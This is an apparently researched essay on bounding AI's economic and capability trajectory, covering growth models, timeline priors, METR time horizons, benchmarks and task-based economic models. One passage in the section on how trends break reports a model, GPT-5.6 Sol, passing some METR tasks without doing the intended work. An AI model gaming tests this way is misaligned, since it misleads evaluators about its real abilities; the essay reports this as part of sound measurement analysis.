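Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, did without separate periods and fitted a single rule to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In essence,

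growth rate = s × Y^B

where Y is world output and s and B are constants. If B is zero, every doubling takes equally long. Roodman gave an estimate of about 0.55 in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*. Each doubling of output then makes growth 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast, and the next doubling takes only 68 per cent as long. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. Under this rule the next doublings would take 13 years, 9 years, 6 years and so on. Because the intervals shrink so quickly, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 years.

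Output would then be infinite, which is impossible. Roodman's full model includes random shocks, such as plagues and wars, and still gives a median date of 2047 for this "explosion", with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either side. In the model, the chance of no explosion is one in 10⁶⁹. Like the collider risk of 10⁻⁴⁰, that number is meaningful only if the model is right. Roodman took the prediction as a sign that an economy whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable, not as a literal forecast.

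The model also fails some of Roodman's own tests. Given only data up to 1700, it produces possible histories in which output in 1820 is lower than it really was about 95 per cent of the time. Real output was also surprisingly high in 1870 and 1913, and surprisingly low since 1990. An older forecast of this kind did worse. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended a similar curve for world population and, apparently as a joke, dated infinite population to Friday 13 November 2026, which has now passed. Population growth peaked in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020.

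Hanson and Roodman both rely on two or three transitions and on poor data about the ancient world. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced an influential set of population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel also found that a one-off jump around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as continuous acceleration. A commenter replied that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better, and that a model with several separate periods has more adjustable parameters, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. Roodman accepted that growth might have sped up in separate episodes, all of them now over, but noted that Hanson's episodes lead to an equally extreme forecast.

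*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) found strong evidence across countries and periods that total factor productivity rises by roughly equal amounts, not equal percentages. If productivity rises by one unit a year, it grows by 2 per cent when it stands at 50 units and by 1 per cent when it stands at 100. This does not directly contradict Roodman's result, because productivity is only one source of growth in total output. But extending the pattern would suggest that percentage growth will decline, whereas under Roodman's rule it rises without limit.

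### Events that have never happened

AGI has never arrived before, so past arrivals cannot provide a base rate. Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. Someone who has seen the sun rise on each of N days, and knows nothing else about it, should put the chance that it rises tomorrow at (N + 1)/(N + 2). The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), a report for what is now Coefficient Giving, begins by applying Laplace's rule of succession to AGI. Counting each year since 1956 as a trial gives 64 failures by 2020. The rule then gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20 per cent chance by the end of 2036.

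Davidson rejected this figure, because the same rule would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50 per cent chance of success in their first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed so fast. Davidson therefore replaced the initial one in two with a lower first-year chance, 1 in N. If the rest of Laplace's rule stays the same, the chance of success within the next m years, after n failures, is

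m / (N + n + m − 1)

With 64 failures and 16 years to go, the probability is 16/(N + 79), where the first-year chance is 1 in N. That is about 4 per cent (16/379) if the first-year chance is 1 in 300, and about 9 per cent (16/179) if it is 1 in 100.

Everything now depends on N, and Davidson looked for it in several reference classes. The table applies the formula to the results.

| Reference class | First-year chance | Chance of AGI from 2021 to 2036 |
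|---|---|---|
| Technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build: lower limit | 1 in 3,000 | 0.5% |
| The same class: conservative estimate | 1 in 300 | 4% |
| The same class: optimistic estimate | 1 in 50 | 12% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | 1 in 170 | 6% |
| Technologies that transform work and society: upper limit | 1 in 130 | 8% |
| Major technologies under development in 2020: upper limit | 1 in 100 | 9% |

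Davidson considered all these arguments fairly weak. The conjectures have the best data but, in Davidson's view, the least relevance. The class of technologies that scientists are trying to build seems most relevant, but all 11 of Davidson's examples were successes, which took a median of 75 years to complete. Listing only successes makes success look more likely than it is, and the conservative estimate is meant to correct for this.

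The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. Research effort and computing power were growing fast, so counting them instead of years gives more trials in the period to 2036. Under the middle assumptions, the estimate rises from 4 per cent when counting years to 8 per cent for research effort and 15 per cent for computing power. Davidson's final combined estimate was 8 per cent, with a plausible range from 1 to 18 per cent. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which explains the method, thought the method was useless because AI research never had a distinct "first trial" that anyone could assign a probability to.

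AI systems improved enormously from 2021 to 2026, but the formula counts those years only as six more failures to develop AGI, which lowers the 1-in-300 estimate for 2036 from 4.2 per cent to 2.6. Davidson acknowledged that the method leaves out evidence about how close researchers are to AGI, and thought in 2021 that this made its near-term estimates too high. The same omission probably now makes them too low. Even a perfect estimate of when a capability will exist would not put a bound on its effects on society.

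### Is AI unlike anything in human experience?

People who reject all such comparisons usually point to particular features of AI, of which adoption speed is the easiest to check. Fang, Tao and Li (2025), in *Closer to Language than Steam*, call ChatGPT the fastest-adopted consumer application in history. But Meta's social network Threads reached 100 million sign-ups in five days in July 2023, compared with two months for ChatGPT, and it changed little outside social media. No technology before the internet spread so fast, but fast sign-ups are now fairly common. The slow part of electrification was rebuilding factories, and nobody has yet shown that firms can reorganise around AI at unprecedented speed.

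Unlike the steam engine, which replaced muscle, AI also replaces thought. Fang and colleagues offer writing and the printing press as precedents, since both took over mental work that people had done by memory or by hand. Plato has Socrates warn that writing would weaken memory. Calculators and computers are closer precedents because they carry out steps of reasoning. The match is partial, as Fang and colleagues agree, because a book stores thoughts and an AI system can produce new ones. Since almost every occupation uses language, these precedents support expecting AI's impact to be very wide in scope, but they don't show how large it will be. Fang and colleagues write a formula in which AI multiplies human mental capacity and effort, but they don't assign values to the multipliers.

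The automation of invention has weaker precedents. Printing helped ideas spread, and organised science produced them faster. Hanson notes that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, and he tentatively suggests that science set industrial growth apart from farming. But people still did the inventing, even with journals, laboratories and computers, so the number of researchers limited the pace. Good imagined machines that could carry out the whole process, including the design of better machines, which would remove that limit. No past case shows how much faster invention would then become.

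Some AI systems also carry out long tasks without a person approving each step. Machines were already acting without supervision in the 1920s, when relays controlled continuous processes in chemical plants, and autopilots later flew aircraft. These devices chose among a few actions that their designers had foreseen. The nearest precedent for open-ended tasks is the delegation of work to employees, agents and companies. But the law of delegation relies on wages, reputation and punishment, which may have no effect on software. When many such systems interact, their combined effects could be hard to trace, so history is probably least helpful as a guide to complexity.

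Each feature of AI therefore has at least a partial precedent, though the precedent for automating invention is weak. AI combines these features in a new way, as the steam engine did with its own. New combinations of this kind are common, so this one does not show that AI's impact has no limit.

### The case for a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that electricity is the right sort of comparison for AI. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant. They argued that inventing AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products each have their own speed limit, and therefore expected the large economic effects to take decades.

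Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence was how little people used AI after trying it. In August 2024 about 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI, but so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Their example was a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

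Scott Alexander and other members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that doctors, lawyers and programmers were already using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve. This reply is weak on its own, because factory owners also bought electric motors long before they rebuilt their factories. The group's stronger argument is that if AI systems can do AI research, a handful of companies could speed up progress enormously without any change in how the rest of the economy works.

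New businesses could also bypass slow adopters. A participant in the discussion of Garfinkel's post imagined an automated sector that doubles every year or two. Once it made up a tenth of the economy, it would add about 5 percentage points to annual growth, even if no older firm had changed. The history of electrification is only partly reassuring, because the new factories that grew faster than old ones in the 1920s still needed workers, whereas a fully automated sector would not.

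In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in their "missing quadrant" essay. They placed themselves between people who expect superintelligence to remake society and people who defend the status quo. They called AI transformative and took seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but did not assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They still expected human and organisational change to set the pace, and urged governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient. Their disagreement with the AI Futures Project is therefore now mainly about whether much faster AI research would lead to much faster economic growth, rather than whether AI will keep improving. The comparison with electricity cannot settle this, because electric motors did not design better motors.

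### What precedent can bound

In electricity's best decade, growth was perhaps half a percentage point a year above average, while Hanson's models allow the economy to double in anywhere from two weeks to four years. Averaging the two does not remove the disagreement, because the result depends mainly on how much weight the forecaster gives to the less likely reference class. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, some 15 points above the world's average since 2000. Giving that outcome only a 5 per cent chance adds about three-quarters of a point to expected growth, which is more than the whole effect suggested by electricity.

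Past cases support some limits. Where AI has to work inside existing hospitals, schools and factories, the history of electricity is good evidence that the full gains will come later than the first purchases. History also shows that growth can speed up a great deal, as it did after the Industrial Revolution. But the largest effect on record is not an upper limit. In 1700 no economy had ever sustained growth at a modern pace, so a limit based on past growth would soon have proved too low.

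Makrehchi argues, more reassuringly, that no past upheaval was a true singularity because institutions eventually absorbed each one. His examples include the exchange of people, crops and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492. European states absorbed that exchange, but the Inca state did not survive it. Because survivors wrote most of the historical record, it makes upheavals look more manageable than they were, much as the Earth's survival once made particle colliders look safer than the evidence justified.

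The choice of reference class usually rests on a belief about causes. A forecaster who thinks firms will still need people for some essential work has a good reason to choose electricity, because people and their habits set the pace of electrification. One who thinks machines will do all the work, including research, has a good reason to look at past jumps in the growth rate. Past revolutions cannot show which forecaster is right, because people were essential to all of them. Evidence about what AI systems can do, and how fast that is changing, is more directly relevant.

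## Extrapolating trends in what AI can do

The most direct way to forecast what AI systems will be able to do is to extend the trend in what they have done so far. A forecaster picks a measure, such as the best score on a test, and fits a curve to past results. The curve is a straight line if the measure rises by equal amounts each year and an exponential if it rises by equal percentages. The forecaster then extends the curve to a future date and adds an error band, often by repeating the calculation on thousands of slightly altered versions of the data and measuring how much the forecast varies. This gives a probability interval for a capability, but it doesn't predict how AI will be deployed or whether it will transform society.

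The method assumes that whatever produced the trend will continue. In AI, the trend comes from companies buying more computing power every year and researchers finding better ways to use it. The error band does not test this assumption. For example, a child's height measured every birthday from two to ten gives a nearly straight line with a narrow band, but extending that line to age thirty predicts an adult more than two and a half metres tall.

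### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, the AI evaluation group. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, rated the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. They used 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. One asks which of four files is a shell script (a short program of typed commands) and takes a person three seconds. Another, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. Professionals with about five years' experience did most of the tasks to supply the times, and the researchers estimated the rest. They then ran each AI system about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to its results:

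p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability and zero into one half. The number β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h, the system's "time horizon", is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a system can complete, not how long it can work alone. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies among tasks that take people the same time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another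 third and had mixed results on the rest.

Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of leading systems against their release dates. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes, which is almost twelve doublings in about six years. On their fitted line, the horizon doubles every 207 days, with a 95 per cent interval of 166 to 240 days. It reaches a month of human work (167 hours) in mid-2029, with an 80 per cent interval about two years wide. They warned that this interval left out most of their uncertainty, which was about whether the trend would change and whether the tests resemble real work.

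The doubling time did change, falling from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135 in 2025, according to ryan_greenblatt (2025) in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reviewed a forecast made seven weeks earlier, in January 2026. Cotra had expected the longest horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance of more than about 40 hours. By early March, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours.

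*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. The last column of the table shows the horizon each system would have had on the original trend line, which reaches 167 hours in mid-2029.

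| System | Released | Measured horizon | Horizon on the seven-month trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.8 hours | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours | 2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 2.6 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | by autumn 2026 | about 40 hours | 5 to 7 hours |

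By autumn 2026 AI systems had reached the level expected in spring 2028 under the original trend. At the newer pace they would be able to do a month of human work by about mid-2027, a year before the 80 per cent interval begins. Capability exceeded the original trend almost at once, so the trend has served so far only as a lower limit.

The pace of improvement is more certain than any single time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times, some of which rest on very few attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could more than double or more than halve a horizon. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the doubling time could be wrong too.

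A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people also does not always mean the same increase in difficulty for a machine. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates difficulty from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, and finds that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and systems would have seemed to improve faster than they did while their horizons were growing from 3 minutes to 30. This cannot explain the recent acceleration, which happened at horizons of several hours, where difficulty rises steadily with length.

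### Test scores and paid projects

The Epoch Capabilities Index, run by Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into one score, so it can keep rising after AI systems have mastered any one of them. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best and ahead of the trend. Five points is about four months of progress at the earlier pace. This single result could mean that progress has sped up or only that this model is unusually good.

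A point on this scale is hard to interpret. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares capability with temperature. An increase of one degree Celsius is the same size anywhere on the scale, but no measure of AI capability has equal steps in that sense. Progress that looks exponential in METR's hours looks roughly steady in Epoch's points, so a limit on the rate of improvement means little unless it specifies the scale. A forecast of when systems will be able to do a particular job avoids this problem.

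The Remote Labor Index comes closer to that. It measures how often AI agents given real freelance projects produce work that reviewers judge at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for two other leading models.

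The best score had risen more than 16-fold. Another such rise would take it to nearly 700 per cent, so an exponential is clearly the wrong curve. A straight line through the two results reaches 80 per cent in December 2027. An S-shaped curve, which flattens as it approaches 100 per cent, reaches 95 per cent on the same date, or 73 per cent if it is fitted to the other models' 21 per cent instead of the best score. Two results are too few to choose between these curves or to estimate an error band.

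### The biological anchors report

An older extrapolation tried to predict when transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution, would arrive. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), usually called the "biological anchors" report, Ajeya Cotra used biology to estimate how much computing it would take to train such a system. The estimates ranged from about 10²⁴ operations, the work a human brain does between birth and adulthood, to about 10⁴¹, the work of all animal nervous systems over the course of evolution. Cotra then projected the price of computing, the efficiency of software and the size of budgets to find when each amount would become affordable.

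Holden Karnofsky summarised the result in 2021 as a chance of more than 10 per cent by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2055 and about 80 per cent by 2100. A range of 17 powers of ten is too wide to identify a particular year. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), Karnofsky accepted many criticisms of the details but still thought the method useful for setting loose limits. Repeating evolution would be an extremely wasteful way to produce intelligence, so if even that might become affordable within a century or so, it would be surprising if no cheaper way worked first.

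Developers had passed the lowest amount by 2022 without producing transformative AI, though Cotra had given that comparison little weight. In 2022 Cotra also moved the central estimate from 2055 to about 2040. By November 2026, Cotra was writing in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year if the current acceleration compounded. Events have not yet shown 2055 to be wrong, but Cotra no longer relies on it. The limit that Karnofsky defended, that transformative AI will probably arrive this century, looks more likely to hold than it did in 2021, but it is too loose to help anyone plan for the 2030s.

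### How trends break

A test stops being informative when systems get nearly everything right. Sarma and colleagues report that leading tests often reach this point within two years of release. The task suite METR introduced in January 2026 had a similar problem. METR (2026) acknowledged that it contained relatively few tasks too hard for the newest models, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* counts only 5 of its 228 tasks as taking a person 16 hours or more. The 95 per cent interval for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR added much longer tasks in November, but it had to estimate how long they would take people, so the table's last row is less certain than the others.

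Forecasters also cannot use the curve to find a ceiling. Growth that will eventually level off looks exponential at first, and METR points out that small differences in the early data produce very different estimates of where it will stop. Kwa and colleagues noted that a future AGI could technically have an infinite horizon.

Scores can also rise for reasons that have little to do with ability. Developers compete on well-known tests and may train their systems for them, and test questions leak into training data. Some systems also find ways to pass without doing the intended work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did this on some tasks when METR tested it in June 2026. According to Metavert, its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

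Most tests consist of tasks that a computer can mark, and developers can train systems most effectively on those same tasks. This could help explain why Kapoor and colleagues saw a widening gap on open-ended work. METR's November update included some tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that AI systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard expected of an employee.

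*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates from Epoch's index that the best systems in September 2026 should have had a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent success. That is 133 times the figure for real work inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the figure for Google (about 9 minutes). The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because 26.7 hours is a reconstruction and not a METR measurement, and staff may give AI some tasks that nobody could complete.

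OpenAI's own figures also show a large gap, but with rapid progress. *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The horizon at 50 per cent success was about three hours on OpenAI's research, compared with a working week on METR's tests. Records like these are a better basis than tests for bounding when AI will be able to do a real job, although they cover only a few months so far.

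A trend can also change because its causes change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark progress had accelerated 1.9-fold since October 2025 (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026), with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thought AI probably accounted for much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence. Outsiders cannot easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

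If AI is now helping to produce better AI, a line fitted to earlier years will predict too little progress. Growth could also slow, since it has depended on spending that cannot rise so fast forever. Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year assumes that the acceleration will keep accelerating, but the acceleration has been visible for only about one year. That is much weaker evidence than the six years of data behind METR's original line, which still underestimated progress.

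### From capability to measured effects

People can forecast AI test scores accurately and still be wrong about other things, such as revenue. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress in 2025. Their median forecasts were close on four of five tests and too low on the other. But they expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of the year, and it reached $30.4 billion. Their revenue forecast was too low even though most of them already expected very rapid progress in AI.

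Revenue is a sign that AI is being deployed, but signs that it is transforming the economy have been much weaker. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a US Federal Reserve staff paper, reviewed evidence mostly available by June 2026. It found small and somewhat mixed effects on the labour market, with some sign of an effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. The effect on overall productivity also appeared small, since US productivity growth had risen in recent years mostly for reasons that predated generative AI. The paper found a clearer effect on prices, with demand for data-centre equipment and more expensive software raising headline inflation, so building AI has so far affected the economy more visibly than using it.

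Company executives gave a similar account. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69 per cent of the firms used AI, about nine in ten executives reported that it had no effect on employment or on sales per employee over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

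They expected larger effects over the next three years, with AI raising productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent and cutting employment by 0.7 per cent. That productivity gain is a little under half a percentage point a year, close to Cowen's estimate for the US economy. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25 per cent over the three years. Employees in the United States, however, expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 per cent.

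Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent (as reported in MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity*, 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. A team that writes code nearly three times as fast must still decide what to build, check that it works and find people who want it. A forecast based on coding speed alone would have overestimated the effect on finished products several times over.

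### Slow diffusion or an early stage

There are two main explanations for these small effects. Kapoor and colleagues favour slow diffusion, in which AI is already good enough to raise output considerably but organisations are slow to make use of it, as they were with electric motors. Better models would then make little difference in the short run, which would put a rough limit on the speed of transformation, whatever happened to METR's time horizons.

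On the early-stage reading, AI that could do valuable work alone barely existed in the years economists have measured. Executives in the survey were describing a period that began around the launch of ChatGPT. Just before the survey started, the best agent could complete only 2.5 per cent of the Remote Labor Index's projects. Small effects were to be expected from such systems, so they put no limit on the effects of systems that can complete 41 per cent or more.

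New companies could help to show whether the main obstacle to productivity gains is slow diffusion or the models themselves. They have no old routines to rearrange, so if slow diffusion is the main obstacle, firms founded around AI should already produce far more per worker than established competitors. If the models are the obstacle, new firms should do only slightly better until the models improve. Productivity should then rise within a few quarters of a large improvement, even at firms that have changed little else. Under slow diffusion, the largest gains should go to firms that reorganised years ago, even when every firm uses the same model.

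Software should provide an early answer, because programmers adopted AI sooner than most workers. If releases catch up with coding activity only after teams change how they review and test their code, that would support slow diffusion, whereas catching up because newer models can also review and test would support the early-stage reading. The executives' forecasts offer another check because they predate the large gains of 2026. If productivity at their firms rises by much more than 1.4 per cent by the end of 2028, the small effects of earlier years will have been a poor guide to how fast AI can change an economy.

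## Economic models of how large the effect could be

An economic model can link what AI systems do to what a whole economy produces. The modeller chooses a few inputs, such as the share of work that AI takes over and the saving on each task, and calculates the growth that would follow. If every input has an upper limit, so does the result. A model can therefore bound the size of the effect even if nothing like AI has happened before, but the bound is only as reliable as the inputs and the equation that combines them.

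### Cost shares and cost savings

The economist Charles Hulten proved the simplest such equation in 1978. Suppose road haulage makes up 5 per cent of an economy's costs, and a better engine makes haulage 20 per cent cheaper. The economy then needs 1 per cent fewer resources to produce the same goods (20 per cent of 5 per cent), so its TFP rises by about 1 per cent. In general,

gain in TFP ≈ share of total costs affected × average cost saving

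Economists can apply Hulten's theorem without knowing how the different tasks fit together. It requires only that markets are efficient, that doubling every input would double output, and that the change is small.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which first circulated in 2024, applied the theorem to AI. He took about 20 per cent of tasks to be exposed to AI, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of those within ten years. The average cost saving on the automated tasks was 14.4 per cent. Multiplying the three gives

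0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

TFP would therefore be about 0.66 per cent higher after ten years, which would add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to growth. Cowen's estimate of a quarter to half a point is roughly four to eight times as large.

No change to a single input could make Acemoglu's estimate large. Even if firms automated every exposed task at the same cost saving, TFP would rise by less than 3 per cent in ten years. For a gain of 10 per cent, AI would have to do about 30 per cent of all tasks and cut their cost by a third.

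The calculation gives a limit only if the changes are small and the list of tasks is fixed. When one task becomes much cheaper, its share of total costs changes, and the theorem does not account for this. It also leaves out work that nobody does yet. A 1950 estimate of the gains from cheaper arithmetic would have started from the wages of clerks who did sums, and missed nearly everything people later did with computers. Acemoglu's inputs also reflected the technology of their time. The 23 per cent, for example, came from a study of computer vision.

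*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Anthropic Institute, estimates that by mid-2026 AI could be used for 14 per cent of the work people do, and that people used it for about a tenth of that, or 1.4 per cent of all work. Where they used it, costs fell by roughly 26 to 36 per cent. Labour accounts for 60 per cent of total costs, so Hulten's theorem implies that AI had already raised TFP by 0.2 to 0.4 per cent since 2024. That is at least a third of the gain Acemoglu expected over ten years.

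This comparison is rough because the measure of AI's reach comes from records of how people use one company's assistant, Claude. The measure gives half weight to tasks on which AI only assists and no weight to tasks for which it is rarely used, so it may well be too low. A gain of 0.4 per cent over two years would be very hard to see in national statistics, so the small productivity effects that Federal Reserve staff found do not contradict it.

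Other economists used similar methods and got much larger results. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel made different assumptions about adoption and about how many tasks firms could profitably automate, and estimated that AI would raise TFP growth by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year. Economists at the OECD estimated 0.25 to 0.6 points, after allowing for industries that use little AI and so hold back the rest. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) reports a 2023 Goldman Sachs estimate of 1.5 points of extra annual growth, and an estimate of 2.8 points by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. Hulten's theorem cannot settle which estimate is right, because the economists disagree about its inputs.

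### Tasks that stay scarce

The theorem fails completely when the saving is enormous. A restaurant whose kitchen could cook unlimited meals for free would still serve only as many diners as its waiters could handle. The value of the free meals would depend on how easily the owner could replace the waiters, perhaps with a buffet.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, e, which measures how easily one task can replace another in production. Suppose the price of one task halves relative to the others. If e is 1, firms use twice as much of it relative to the others, and its share of their spending stays the same. If e is 0.5, they use only about 1.4 times as much, and its share falls. If e is 0, they use the tasks in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

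Suppose now that a group of tasks makes up a share s of costs, and that AI multiplies the amount of those tasks by q while the amount of everything else stays the same. In the standard model, which assumes the same e between all tasks,

output relative to today = (s × q^(−(1−e)/e) + 1 − s)^(−e/(1−e))

If e is below 1, the power on q is negative, so the first term in the bracket shrinks towards zero as q grows. Even if AI supplies an unlimited amount of those tasks, output cannot exceed

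(1 − s)^(−e/(1−e))

times its present level. With e at 0.5 this is simply 1/(1 − s). Making half of all tasks free would double output, and making nine-tenths of them free would multiply it by ten. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of US GDP, so unlimited free software would make the country only about 2 per cent richer. Most of the gain also comes early. If AI did ten times as much of half the tasks, output would already rise by 82 per cent, and no further improvement in those tasks could do more than complete the doubling.

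If e is 1 or more, there is no ceiling, because a large enough amount of the cheap tasks can make up for any shortage of the others.

Software development may be an example of a ceiling. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found coding activity up 180 per cent and releases up 30 per cent. With e at 0.5, the formula would produce that gap if coding made up about 36 per cent of the cost of a release. Unlimited free code would then raise releases by at most 56 per cent, until AI also took over some of the other work, such as checking the code. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect checking to become the main constraint on the whole economy. In their model, machines can do more and more at almost no cost, but people have limited time to check whether the results can be trusted.

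The formula also assumes that the people who used to do the automated tasks do nothing else. If they can all move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, the limit rises to (1 − s)^(−1/(1−e)). With e at 0.5, making half of all tasks free would then multiply output by four instead of two, and making nine-tenths free would multiply it by 100 instead of ten. The limit for a given s probably lies between these figures, because only some accountants, for example, can retrain as nurses.

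The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use a version of this second formula in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), where they call the scarce tasks "weak links". They set e at 0.3. If nine-tenths of tasks became free, output would then multiply by only 2.7 if workers stayed put, or by 27 if they moved. The ceiling is very sensitive to e, and economists disagree about the value of e. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, and mention published estimates both below and above 1.

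Jones and Tonetti support their low value of e with evidence on how easily firms replace labour with capital. Recent studies put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at about 0.3 to 0.7, and it should be higher than the one between tasks because firms can also change which tasks they automate. Jones and Tonetti also note that the share of US business income going to the owners of computers fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent even as computing power grew enormously, as we would expect if e were below 1. But all this evidence comes from changes far smaller than the ones at issue, and people might find more ways around a scarce task if everything else were nearly free.

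Jones and Tonetti also used their model to explain past growth. To find out which tasks American industries had automated and when, they queried ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call a "heroic measurement". They concluded that machines had improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performed, and that 87 per cent of the growth in TFP up to 2023 would not have occurred if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. Automation's contribution depends heavily on how it is defined, however. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk on an earlier version, put it at about half.

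If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, the model projects that annual growth will reach only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If the whole economy instead starts to improve as fast as the computer industry has, growth speeds up until incomes become infinite around 2060. Infinite income is impossible, so the model stops making sense at that point. In the model, growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links, and it stays fairly modest until shortly before then.

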